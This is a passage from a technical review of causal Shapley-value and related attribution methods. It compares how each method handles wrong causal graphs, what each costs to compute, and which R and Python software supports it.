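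LiNGAM can find the direction of every arrow, but it needs stronger assumptions: linear effects, noise that isn't normally distributed, and no hidden common causes. For example, let $X$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let $N$ be independent noise with the same distribution, and let $Y = X + N$. If we predict $Y$ from $X$, the error is $N$, which is independent of $X$. If we predict $X$ from $Y$, the best linear prediction is $Y/2$. Its error is 0 when $Y$ is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when $Y$ is 0. The error therefore depends on $Y$, which rules out an arrow from $Y$ to $X$. If $X$ and $N$ were normally distributed, the errors would be independent in both directions, and we couldn't tell the arrow's direction from the data.

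Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley values on 3,000 randomly generated linear models with eight features and non-normal noise, using LiNGAM to find each graph. They studied how knowing one feature changes the apparent importance of another. Where the known feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it distorted the other feature's importance, but setting its value did not. So the method can work without prior causal knowledge, at least on data generated to meet LiNGAM's assumptions. Martin and Haufe say that, in general, finding a valid graph is hard and often requires an expert.

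### Asking a language model

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, got a graph from ChatGPT. Their method extends asymmetric Shapley values by giving each feature a weight, and is the same as the causes-first approach when the weights are equal. They gave ChatGPT a description of the twelve census features and the two groups that Frye and colleagues had used, then asked whether the grouping was reasonable. The reply was that the grouping was not very realistic because it left out obvious links, such as the one from education to occupation. It also included 26 proposed arrows.

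Only 12 of the 26 arrows are needed to determine which orders put causes before effects. The arrow from age to occupation, for example, adds no constraint, because age already comes before education and education before occupation. Shapley Flow would need all 26 arrows to be right, because it assigns credit to each one.

The new graph adds 11 ordered pairs to the old one, such as education before occupation, and drops four, though Lee and colleagues describe it as adding relations. Race and native country no longer have to come before marital status or relationship, so the calculation can now add a person's marital status before their race. ChatGPT's answer doesn't mention this change. Lee and colleagues say they make no causal claim for the graph, and they use it only to see how the credit changes. That is a sensible use, but it doesn't tell us how often a language model gets an arrow right.

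### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to remove the need for a supplied graph by building causal discovery into the attribution. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the PC algorithm on the features and the outcome together.
2. Estimate the strength of each arrow with an algorithm called IDA, which goes through the graphs that PC could not tell apart and estimates the effects in each. Take the mean for each arrow.
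3. Multiply the strengths along every path from a feature to the outcome, and add up the paths. Call the total $W_i$.
4. Compute causal Shapley values $\phi_i$ on the discovered graph, drawing each unknown feature from a linear regression on its causes.
5. Multiply each feature's value by its share of the total strength, and rescale the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

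In symbols, the final credit is

$$\phi_i^{\text{final}} = c\,\gamma_i\,\phi_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}$$

where $c$ is the rescaling factor.

The mean in step 2 hides disagreement between the possible graphs. If IDA finds an effect of 2 in one graph and 0 in another, the data don't determine whether the effect exists, but Causal SHAP uses 1 without reporting the uncertainty.

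Step 5 causes more serious trouble. Causal Shapley values already reflect how strongly each feature affects the prediction, so the weights count strength twice. Rescaling can then reverse the signs. Suppose two independent features have means of 0, the outcome is $2x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, and the model is $f = 2x_1 + x_2$. For the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -3$, the prediction is −1 and the ordinary credits are 2 and −3. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the weighted credits are 4/3 and −1, which add up to 1/3. To bring the total to −1, the method multiplies both by −3:

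$$\phi_1^{\text{final}} = -4, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{final}} = 3$$

The feature that raised the prediction now appears to have lowered it, and vice versa. Ng and colleagues prove that the credits before rescaling are consistent, meaning that a feature's credit can't fall when its contribution to the model grows. Rescaling can break this property, although they say it is easy to see that it still holds. If the model ignored $x_1$, the credit of $x_1$ would be 0, and raising its contribution to 2 lowers that credit to −4.

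The weights also depend on what causes the outcome in the world, rather than on what the model uses. In one artificial data set from the Causal SHAP paper, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, which has no effect on cancer. The PC algorithm found the correct graph, and Causal SHAP gave coffee a credit of 0. Standard SHAP gave it between 1.8 and 2.0, which indicates that the trained model did rely on coffee. An auditor who saw only the 0 would conclude that the model ignored it.

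Ng and colleagues count coffee's 0 as a success because their benchmark applies SHAP only to the features with a direct causal path to the outcome, here smoking and stress. Smoking's credit was 5.22 in the benchmark, 5.35 with Causal SHAP and 3.95 with marginal values. But a calculation that leaves coffee out can't show how a model that includes coffee works.

The method can fail altogether in medical data, where the disease often causes the test results. In the blood test example, neither breakfast nor the glucose reading affects diabetes, so both have a total strength of 0 and their weights are 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

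The two real data sets covered irritable bowel syndrome, with 31 features and 294 patients for training, and colorectal cancer, with 21 features and 18,321 people. Ng and colleagues gave a model its features one at a time, starting with those each method ranked highest, and used AUROC to measure how well it distinguished patients from healthy people. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

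| Method | Bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.859 | 0.627 |
| Conditional | 0.859 | 0.624 |
| Kernel SHAP (standard software) | 0.855 | 0.626 |
| Marginal | 0.853 | 0.589 |
| Asymmetric | 0.823 | 0.618 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.827 | 0.587 |

The standard deviations over five runs were mostly between 0.01 and 0.04, so Causal SHAP's lead means little. Asymmetric values and Shapley Flow also used PC and IDA. On the bowel syndrome data, both did worse than all three methods without a graph. On the colorectal cancer data, Shapley Flow came last, but asymmetric values did better than marginal values. The weak results could mean that the graph was wrong, or that the test rewards features that predict the disease whether or not they cause it.

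Ng and colleagues did not measure errors in the discovered graph. The PC algorithm recovered the true graph for both artificial data sets, and nobody knows the true graph for the real ones. They leave hidden variables and averaging over several possible graphs to future work.

### The bike example with the wrong graph

The table shows how such errors change the credit in the running example. It lists the credit for season, then temperature, under each assumption about why the two are correlated. For Shapley Flow, each number is the sum of the credit on that feature's outgoing arrows, so the two numbers don't have to add up to 30.

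| Assumed story | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric, causes first | Shapley Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season causes temperature | 0, 30 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 | 10, 20 | 10, 30 |
| Temperature causes season | 0, 30 | 5, 25 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
| Hidden common cause | 0, 30 | 5, 25 | 0, 30 | 5, 25 | 0, 30 |
| Mutual influence | 0, 30 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 | Not allowed |

If season causes temperature but the analyst draws the arrow backwards, season loses all its credit under every method that uses the graph. If the two are correlated only because of a hidden common cause but the analyst draws an arrow from season to temperature, season gains 5 under causal and asymmetric values and 10 under Shapley Flow. The model and the data are the same in every row, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from either.

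If the graph omits the arrow between season and temperature, causal Shapley values and Shapley Flow treat the two as unrelated and give season 0. Season's asymmetric Shapley value falls from 10 to 5 instead, because that method takes only the feature order from the graph and still gets the correlation from the data.

For the same reason, a mistake about the order can change asymmetric values only within limits. Season contributes 10 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its credit stays between 0 and 10 whatever order the analyst assumes. An analyst can compute a feature's highest and lowest contributions over all orders before drawing a graph. If the two are close, the order hardly matters. Causal values have no such limit, because the graph changes the value function. In the salary example, education's credit could be 5 or −5 with the same data.

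If both directions of an arrow are equally likely, averaging the asymmetric values over the possible graphs gives the conditional values, as Rozenfeld found for small graphs. With two features, then, averaging doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the direction. Reporting both values for season, 10 and 0, would at least show that its credit depends on the direction of the arrow.

### Leaving out an intermediate feature

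Suppose season affects temperature through sunshine, which isn't in the data. A direct arrow from season to temperature can represent this path without changing any of the numbers above. Leaving out sunshine becomes a problem when it also affects another feature.

Suppose each unit of sunshine raises the temperature by one unit and lowers the humidity by one unit. The model's prediction is still ten times the temperature. On the example day, season is 2, sunshine and temperature are both 3, and humidity is −3. As before, the season accounts for 1 of the 3 units of sunshine.

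Without sunshine in the data, temperature and humidity are perfectly correlated, with nothing in the data to explain why. A careful analyst suspects a hidden common cause, but another might draw an arrow from humidity to temperature. The numbers in the table are the credits of season, sunshine, temperature and humidity, with a dash where sunshine is missing.

| Method | Sunshine recorded | Omitted, common cause suspected | Omitted, arrow from humidity to temperature |
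|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 3.3, 13.3, 13.3, 0 | 5, –, 25, 0 | 3.3, –, 13.3, 13.3 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 10, 20, 0, 0 | 10, –, 10, 10 | 10, –, 0, 20 |
| Shapley Flow | 10, 30, 30, 0 | 10, –, 30, 0 | 10, –, 30, 30 |

Humidity affects neither the temperature nor the forecast. But if the graph includes the wrong arrow, causal values and Shapley Flow give humidity as much credit as temperature, and asymmetric values give it all of temperature's credit. Even without that arrow, asymmetric values give humidity a credit of 10, because humidity reveals how sunny the day was.

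Season's credit is 10 in every column for asymmetric values and Shapley Flow. An error further down the graph doesn't change it as long as the graph still captures how much season changes the temperature. So someone who only wants to know the first cause's credit needs less of the graph to be right.

The PC algorithm would not prevent this mistake. Temperature and humidity stay correlated whatever the season, so it would keep the line between them.

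### Damaging a graph on purpose

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, measured what happens when part of a graph is wrong. Their method, which isn't based on Shapley values, moves the features gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the resulting changes in the model's output. Each feature moves partly in response to its causes, and the causes get credit for that part.

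Michiels and colleagues tested the method on simulated cells with a known gene network. They wanted to find the transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) that drive a cell from one state to another. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8 on a measure of how highly it ranked these factors. They then removed, reversed or added arrows among the genes that control the change.

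| Share of arrows | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

The same changes among background genes, which play no part in the process, never brought the score below 96. So the accuracy of the part of the graph that leads to the answer matters more than the accuracy of the whole graph.

Michiels and colleagues think that false arrows do little harm because the method fits a function that predicts each gene from its supposed causes, and a false cause gets almost no weight in that function. They attribute the harm from removed and reversed arrows to lost information. That doesn't explain why reversing a quarter of the arrows lowers the score by 19 points while removing a quarter lowers it by only 4. A likely reason is that an effect also predicts its cause, so the fitted function gives a reversed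 arrow real weight and assigns credit in the wrong direction.

The result for added arrows may be too optimistic for real data. Michiels and colleagues kept all the true arrows when they added false ones, and once the function has all of a gene's true causes, an unrelated gene can't improve the prediction. People who draw graphs tend instead to add false arrows between variables that are correlated because of a hidden cause. Such an arrow gets weight in the fitted function because the association is real, as with humidity and temperature. The result also doesn't apply to asymmetric values, where even an arrow of zero strength can change the credit by fixing the order, as the XOR example showed.

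A method that receives the graph could also score well just by crediting genes near the top of it. To check this, Michiels and colleagues looked separately at six transitions between cell states, each driven by different factors. Their method ranked the right factors highly in all six, while one method without the graph did so in two and another in none. Since the graph was the same for every cell, the differences in ranking between transitions must have come from the model and the cells. This test would be harder for Causal SHAP, because its weights $\gamma_i$ are the same for every case.

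For causes-first values, Lee and colleagues made smaller changes to ChatGPT's graph. They deleted each of the 12 arrows that affect these values, one at a time, and separately added 20 new ones. For most single changes, the total change in the twelve credits was less than 5 percent of their overall size, and the correlation between the old and new credits was above 0.97. A few arrows had larger effects, as did cuts that split the graph into two halves. Replacing the two groups of Frye and colleagues with ChatGPT's graph changed the credits noticeably.

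The new arrows only had to avoid creating a cycle, so some were impossible, such as one from marital status to race. A small change in credit is therefore not evidence that an arrow is plausible.

These results suggest that one wrong arrow rarely matters much, but the test was fairly lenient. It included no reversed arrows, and it used global credits, which average over many people and can hide large changes for one person. The overall measure can also hide a large relative change in a small credit. If the twelve credits have an overall size of 10, a credit that triples from 0.2 to 0.6 counts as a change of only 4 percent.

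Lee and colleagues don't claim that their method is robust. They argue that it shouldn't be, because a real change in the causal structure should change the credit. They recommend the test for finding the arrows that most need checking. This is good advice for any of these methods, especially do-Shapley values, because *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* lists sensitivity to graph errors as a limitation but tests only correct graphs.

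### Pixels and words

A causal graph needs variables that mean the same thing in every case. Temperature in the bike data meets this requirement, but the pixel in row 40 and column 60 of a photograph may show a cat's ear in one picture and the sky in the next. Although neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, there is no general answer to whether one affects the other. Usually both depend on the object photographed, its position and the light, none of which are recorded in the data.

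Text has the same problem. The fifth word of a sentence can be a name in one review and a negation in another. Word counts have a more stable definition, but "not" can still reverse the meaning of one sentence and add nothing to another. Word order doesn't show which words cause which either, because writers often choose an early word with a later one in mind.

Martin and Haufe point to causal representation learning, which tries to recover variables such as an object's shape or position from the raw data. An analyst could then draw a graph over these variables. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim tested their counterfactual values on images of coloured digits, which had such variables (digit and hue) only because the images were artificial. With ordinary photographs, the analyst would have to trust both the recovered variables and the arrows between them.

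### Does a method without a graph assume one anyway?

Wang and colleagues expect the objection that complete causal graphs are hard to get. They answer that causal relationships are well established in fields such as healthcare and that causal discovery is improving. Their main argument is that existing methods already make causal assumptions, and Shapley Flow only makes them explicit.

The last point is partly right, but the hidden graph comes from how the reader interprets the values, not from the calculation. Anyone who reads marginal values as the effects of changing the features themselves assumes that no feature affects another, as the theorem of Heskes and colleagues implies. An auditor who asks only how the program responds to its input fields doesn't make that assumption. Someone who reads conditional values as information about the prediction makes no causal assumption either.

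A drawn graph isn't necessarily better than none, even for readers who want to know about effects in the world. In the salary example, an analyst who draws an arrow from education to seniority and overlooks family wealth gives education a causal credit of 5, while marginal values give it 0. The right answer depends on the true effect of education on seniority, which the analyst can't determine from the data.

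| True causal credit of education | Error with the drawn graph | Error with marginal values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| −5 | 10 | 5 |

The drawn graph is more accurate than marginal values only when education accounts for most of the correlation, which here means that its true credit is above 2.5. The graph does make the assumption explicit, so a colleague who knows about family wealth can see the arrow and object to it. A bar chart of marginal values has no arrow for her to question, though readers may take its 0 to mean that education has no effect on salary.

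## What the calculations cost and which software exists

The number of coalitions, orders or paths needed to compute the credits can grow exponentially with the number of features. For each coalition, the analyst also has to draw values for the unknown features from an estimate of their distribution. Shapley Flow and do-Shapley values also need a fitted causal model, but the analyst can fit it once and use it for every prediction.

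### Coalitions, orders and paths

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions and $d!$ orders. The census model has 12 features, which gives 4,096 coalitions and 479,001,600 orders. A program doesn't have to go through the orders one by one, because the same coalitions recur across them and it can store each $v(S)$ after computing it once.

The causes-first values of Frye and colleagues put four features before the other eight. This leaves

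$$4!\times 8! = 24\times 40{,}320 = 967{,}680$$

orders. It also removes most coalitions, because one of the eight later features can be known only if all four earlier ones are. There are $2^4 = 16$ coalitions of the earlier features alone and $2^8 = 256$ that contain all four of them. One coalition appears in both counts, so the total is 271. Asymmetric values therefore take about a fifteenth of the work of conditional values. Causal values average over all orders and need all 4,096 coalitions.

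By default, the software package shapr runs the model on 1,000 samples per coalition, so explaining one person takes about 4.1 million runs with causal values and 271,000 with asymmetric values.

For Shapley Flow, the cost depends on the number of paths. If none of the 12 features affects another, there are 12 paths to the output. If every feature affects all the later ones and has its own noise node, there are

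$$2^{11}+2^{10}+\dots+1 = 4{,}095$$

because a path that starts at the first feature can pass through any selection of the other 11, and so on down the list. The depth-first search runs the model at the end of every path and does this again for each order. With the 10,000 orders that Wang and colleagues sampled, one comparison takes between 120,000 and 41 million runs, depending on how many arrows the graph has.

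At 30 features there are more than a billion coalitions, so software has to sample them. The usual method, Kernel SHAP, relies on the fact that Shapley values also solve a weighted regression in which each coalition is one data point:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S} k(S)\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The constant $\phi_0$ is the average prediction. The weights are infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the credits to add up to the prediction minus this average. The other weights are largest for coalitions with almost no features or almost all of them. A program can draw coalitions in proportion to these weights and fit the regression to the sample.

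Jullum and colleagues describe two improvements to how coalitions are sampled. The program pairs each coalition it draws with the coalition of all the other features, and it corrects the weights for the chance that a coalition is never drawn. In their tests, the improved method matched the accuracy of the standard method with 5 to 50 percent as many coalitions. Pairing doesn't suit asymmetric values, because the partner of "season known, temperature unknown" is "temperature known, season unknown", which a causes-first order rules out.

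### Drawing the unknown features

A poor estimate of how the features vary together gives wrong credits, even if the graph is correct and the calculation includes every coalition. Marginal Shapley values are the exception, because they can use random rows of the data.

The simplest choice is to treat the features as jointly Gaussian. The mean of the unknown features is then a linear function of the known ones:

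$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}\mid x_S]=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

where $\mu$ contains the averages and $\Sigma$ the covariances, both taken from the training data. This is fast, but it misses curved relations, and it can draw impossible values such as a negative wind speed.

A Gaussian copula avoids the impossible values. It converts each feature to a normal scale according to its rank, draws the unknown features on that scale, and converts them back to values that occur in the data. But the relation between features is still Gaussian. In the bike data, a copula would miss the link between the day number and the cosine that encodes the season, as the fitted Gaussian did. The cosine takes nearly the same values before and after New Year 2012, the middle of the data, so no rescaling of either feature makes the two rise together.

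A variational autoencoder is more flexible than a Gaussian because it can learn curved relations and separate clusters. It is a neural network trained to fill in features hidden at random, so a single network covers all coalitions. Its errors are harder to predict than a Gaussian's, because no simple formula describes what it has learned and a small data set may contain too few examples of a rare combination of feature values. Conditional inference trees are also flexible. They draw from training rows that fall into the same branch as the case being explained, but almost every coalition needs a separate tree.

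Another approach skips estimating the feature distribution and trains a regression to predict the model's output from only the known features. This gives $v(S)$ directly for conditional and asymmetric values. It doesn't work for causal values, because the regression estimates the average output when the known features are observed at certain values, while causal values require the average when they are set to those values.

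To help users choose between estimates of $v(S)$, shapr reports the squared difference between the prediction $f(x)$ and the estimated $v(S)$, averaged over many cases and coalitions. The true conditional expectation would give the lowest possible score, so a lower score means a better estimate. Users can rank methods by this score, but they can't tell how far the best one is from the truth, because the lowest possible score is unknown.

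It is also the wrong measure for causal values. In the hotel example, where the model uses only season, the correct causal $v$ is 0 when only temperature is known. An estimate that wrongly treated temperature as evidence about the season would get a better score because it would predict the model's output more accurately.

Causal values also take more computation per coalition, because the program draws each group of features given the values just drawn for earlier groups. After the first step, each of the 1,000 samples has a different set of known values, so the program has to call the estimator 1,000 times. Jullum and colleagues therefore recommend the Gaussian or copula method where it fits the data, and the autoencoder otherwise.

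### Interventions that block other interventions

Witter and colleagues found a way to compute do-Shapley values exactly without evaluating every coalition. If season affects bike rentals only through temperature, setting the season makes no difference once the temperature is set. Coalitions that differ only in such blocked features have the same value, so one estimate is enough for each group of them.

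Parafita and colleagues had already used this to avoid repeated work: their program drew coalitions at random, and looked up the stored value if it had already met the class. The newer algorithm finds all the classes from the graph:

1. Start with the coalition of all features.
2. Erase the arrows into its members. Members that still have a path to the outcome are unblocked.
3. Remove each unblocked member in turn. Each coalition that results is the largest in its class.
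4. Treat these smaller coalitions in the same way, skipping any that have already come up, until only the empty one is left.
5. Estimate the expected outcome once for each class, multiply it by the combined weight of the class's coalitions in Shapley's formula, and add up the results.

Suppose season affects temperature, and temperature and holidays affect the number of rentals. As in the earlier example, the season raises expected rentals by 10 when the temperature can change with it, and setting the temperature raises them by 30. The holiday adds 6.

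The algorithm starts with all three features. Temperature blocks season, so the unblocked members are temperature and holiday. Removing temperature leaves season and holiday, and removing holiday leaves season and temperature. In the first of these pairs nothing is blocked, so the next coalitions are season alone and holiday alone. In the second pair only temperature is unblocked, and removing it gives season alone again. The empty coalition comes last. The algorithm has found six classes among the eight coalitions:

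| Coalitions in the class | Expected rentals above average |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Season | 10 |
| Holiday | 6 |
| Season and holiday | 16 |
| Temperature; season and temperature | 30 |
| Temperature and holiday; all three | 36 |

Season's credit needs only four of these values. Joining a coalition that contains temperature keeps it in the same class, so those terms vanish, and

$$\phi_{\text{season}}=\tfrac13(10-0)+\tfrac16(16-6)=5$$

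Temperature gets 25 and the holiday 6.

How much computation this saves depends on the graph. If 12 features form a chain that ends in the outcome, there are 13 classes, including the empty coalition. If all 12 affect the outcome directly, no feature blocks another's effect, and there are 4,096 classes.

That limits the algorithm's use for causal Shapley values, which explain a model's output, although Witter and colleagues make no distinction between them and do-Shapley values. Each input that a model uses has its own arrow to the output, so if the model uses all 12, the algorithm saves no computation. It helps only with inputs that the model ignores, such as season in the original bike example.

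When there are too many classes to evaluate, Witter and colleagues sample them. Their program starts from a few random coalitions and moves to neighbouring classes by adding or removing a feature, favouring classes with more weight in the formula. It never evaluates the same class twice. Existing estimators then use the results. The answer is exact if the program reaches every class.

Across 156 real data sets, the number of classes was often well below $2^d$. These counts used graphs estimated with GRaSP and left out features with no path to the outcome. When the program could run as many evaluations as there were classes, its error fell to the limit of computer precision, while standard estimators still had errors with twice as many evaluations.

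The class counts, unlike the accuracy results, depend on whether the graphs are right. GRaSP favours graphs with few arrows, which usually means more blocking. A graph in which an expert drew direct arrows from most features to the outcome would save less computation. Witter and colleagues also chose data sets small enough to check every coalition, so the counts are weak evidence about problems with hundreds of features.

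### Exact asymmetric values

For asymmetric values, Companeetz and colleagues use a different kind of equivalence class, which groups orders separately for each feature. Two orders are in the same class if the same features come before that feature, in any arrangement, because its contribution is then the same in both.

If one root cause has 11 effects that don't affect each other, the root comes first and the effects can follow in any of $11! = 39{,}916{,}800$ orders. For each effect, the other ten can each come before or after it, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ classes. The root has only one class.

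When the data follow this graph, computing ordinary conditional Shapley values is #P-hard, even for a model that uses one feature. This means that no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Asymmetric Shapley values avoid this difficulty because they always add the root before any of its effects. Given the root, the effects are independent of each other, so the remaining calculation is the same as for independent features, and efficient algorithms for it exist for decision trees.

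The general algorithm works for trees, where each feature has at most one direct cause. A feature's causes always come before it and its effects always after it, so only unrelated features can come either before or after. The algorithm groups the orders into classes by which unrelated features come before the feature, then counts the orders in each class, since classes differ in size. Companeetz and colleagues tested it on Child, a standard test network, after removing some arrows because the original has features connected by more than one route. The resulting network had $7.41\times10^{11}$ orders but only about 2,003 classes per feature on average, and finding the classes took less than a second. The number of classes can still grow exponentially when a tree has many branches.

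Van de Wiel and colleagues also count orders recursively, over groups of features, to find the weight of each coalition. These weights depend on which feature is being explained. For example, three orders of genes, age and tumour stage put genes before stage. Across these orders, stage joins genes alone once and genes and age together twice, so the weights of these coalitions for stage are 1/3 and 2/3. Age joins the empty coalition, genes alone, and genes and stage together once each, so each has weight 1/3 for age.

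For larger graphs, an analyst can sample orders, but picking each next feature with equal probability from those available makes some orders too likely. In the same example, either genes or age can come first, and only one of the three orders begins with age. Equal probabilities would put age first half the time instead of a third of the time. Companeetz and colleagues therefore choose each feature with probability proportional to the number of orders that begin with it. Drawing 1,000 orders for Child took 1.1 seconds and gave credits with an average relative error of about 8 percent. The largest relative errors were for credits close to zero.

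Their timings leave out the harder part of most real problems, because they used decision trees and a known distribution for which the program could compute each $v(S)$ exactly and quickly. With a neural network and an estimated distribution, sampling the unknown features could easily take longer than dealing with the orders.

### Following gradients instead of coalitions

Causal Integrated Gradients, the method of Michiels and colleagues, goes from the baseline to the actual case in about 100 small steps instead of using coalitions. At each step it uses the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature.

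They compared the gradient method with causal Shapley values on artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features, giving both methods the true causal functions. They judged the results against the effect of changing one feature from its baseline to its actual value, given the features that have no causes in the graph. For the features without causes, the gradient method ranked the effects almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate. Conditional Shapley values did much worse. Michiels and colleagues report that running time fell from hours to minutes.

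The accuracy comparison is a little unfair to causal Shapley values. To keep the running time manageable, Michiels and colleagues averaged over only 10 orders, or 4 with 464 or more features. The reference also gives a root cause credit for its whole effect, whereas causal Shapley values are designed to divide that credit between the cause and the variables it affects. The comparison did not include asymmetric Shapley values, which credit root causes first.

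Growth rates explain less of the difference in speed than one might expect. For a graph with many arrows, the running time of the gradient method grows with the square of the number of features, as does that of causal Shapley values with a fixed number of sampled orders. But keeping the Shapley values accurate takes more orders as features are added. For a graph with few arrows, the gradient method's running time can be proportional to the number of features.

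On real data with 6,941 genes, fitting the causal functions took 1.8 hours and explaining 5,090 cells took another 2 hours. Michiels and colleagues considered causal Shapley values infeasible for data of that size. These times are for a single baseline, but Shapley values usually compare a case with the whole population. On their simulated cells, averaging over 100 baselines raised the total time from 29 minutes to 18.8 hours. The method also needs a model with gradients, so it can't explain the XGBoost models used in the bike and nutrition experiments.

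### What an analyst can install

The most complete software for asymmetric and causal values is shapr, a package for the programming language R. The user supplies the model, the training data, the cases to explain, the average prediction and a method for estimating $v(S)$. Three further settings choose the kind of Shapley value:

| Kind of value | `asymmetric` | `causal_ordering` | `confounding` |
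|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | False | None | None |
| Marginal | False | None | True |
| Asymmetric | True | Groups of features, causes first | None |
| Causal | False | Groups of features, causes first | True or false for each group |
| Causal, causes first | True | Groups of features, causes first | True or false for each group |

The causal order from the bike-rental experiment reduces the number of coalitions from 128 to 20. Jullum and colleagues found a minimal difference between the asymmetric values and the causes-first causal values, so an analyst who has settled on a causes-first order could often use the asymmetric values and avoid the extra computation of causal sampling.

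The format requires every feature to be in a group, so the user can't leave age unranked, even for asymmetric values.

Small problems take little time to compute. shapr took 9.8 seconds to compute conditional Shapley values for 146 days, using conditional inference trees and 40 of the 128 coalitions. It can also add coalitions until the estimated uncertainty is small enough, which took 90 coalitions in this case. Explaining groups of features instead of single features also saves time. Three groups have only eight coalitions, but the result doesn't separate temperature from feeling temperature if both are in the same group.

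Python users can call shapr through shaprpy, a companion library that supports asymmetric and causal values but requires R and can't yet run calculations in parallel. Two older R packages are more limited. CauSHAPley, from Heskes and colleagues, computes causal values only with the Gaussian method. ShapFlex has a partial version of asymmetric values, but it is experimental and had gone five years without maintenance when Jullum and colleagues reviewed it in 2025.

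SHAP, the widely used Python package, mainly computes marginal values. One of its methods for tree models is meant to estimate conditional values but is often badly biased. None of the SHAP estimators in Jullum and colleagues' review computes asymmetric values, causal values or Shapley Flow. Michiels and colleagues computed causal values by combining SHAP's routine for sampling feature orders with their own program for drawing feature values under the do-operator. SHAP can also plot results from shaprpy.

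Shapley Flow isn't among the options in shapr either. An analyst who wants credits for arrows needs separate code for the depth-first search.
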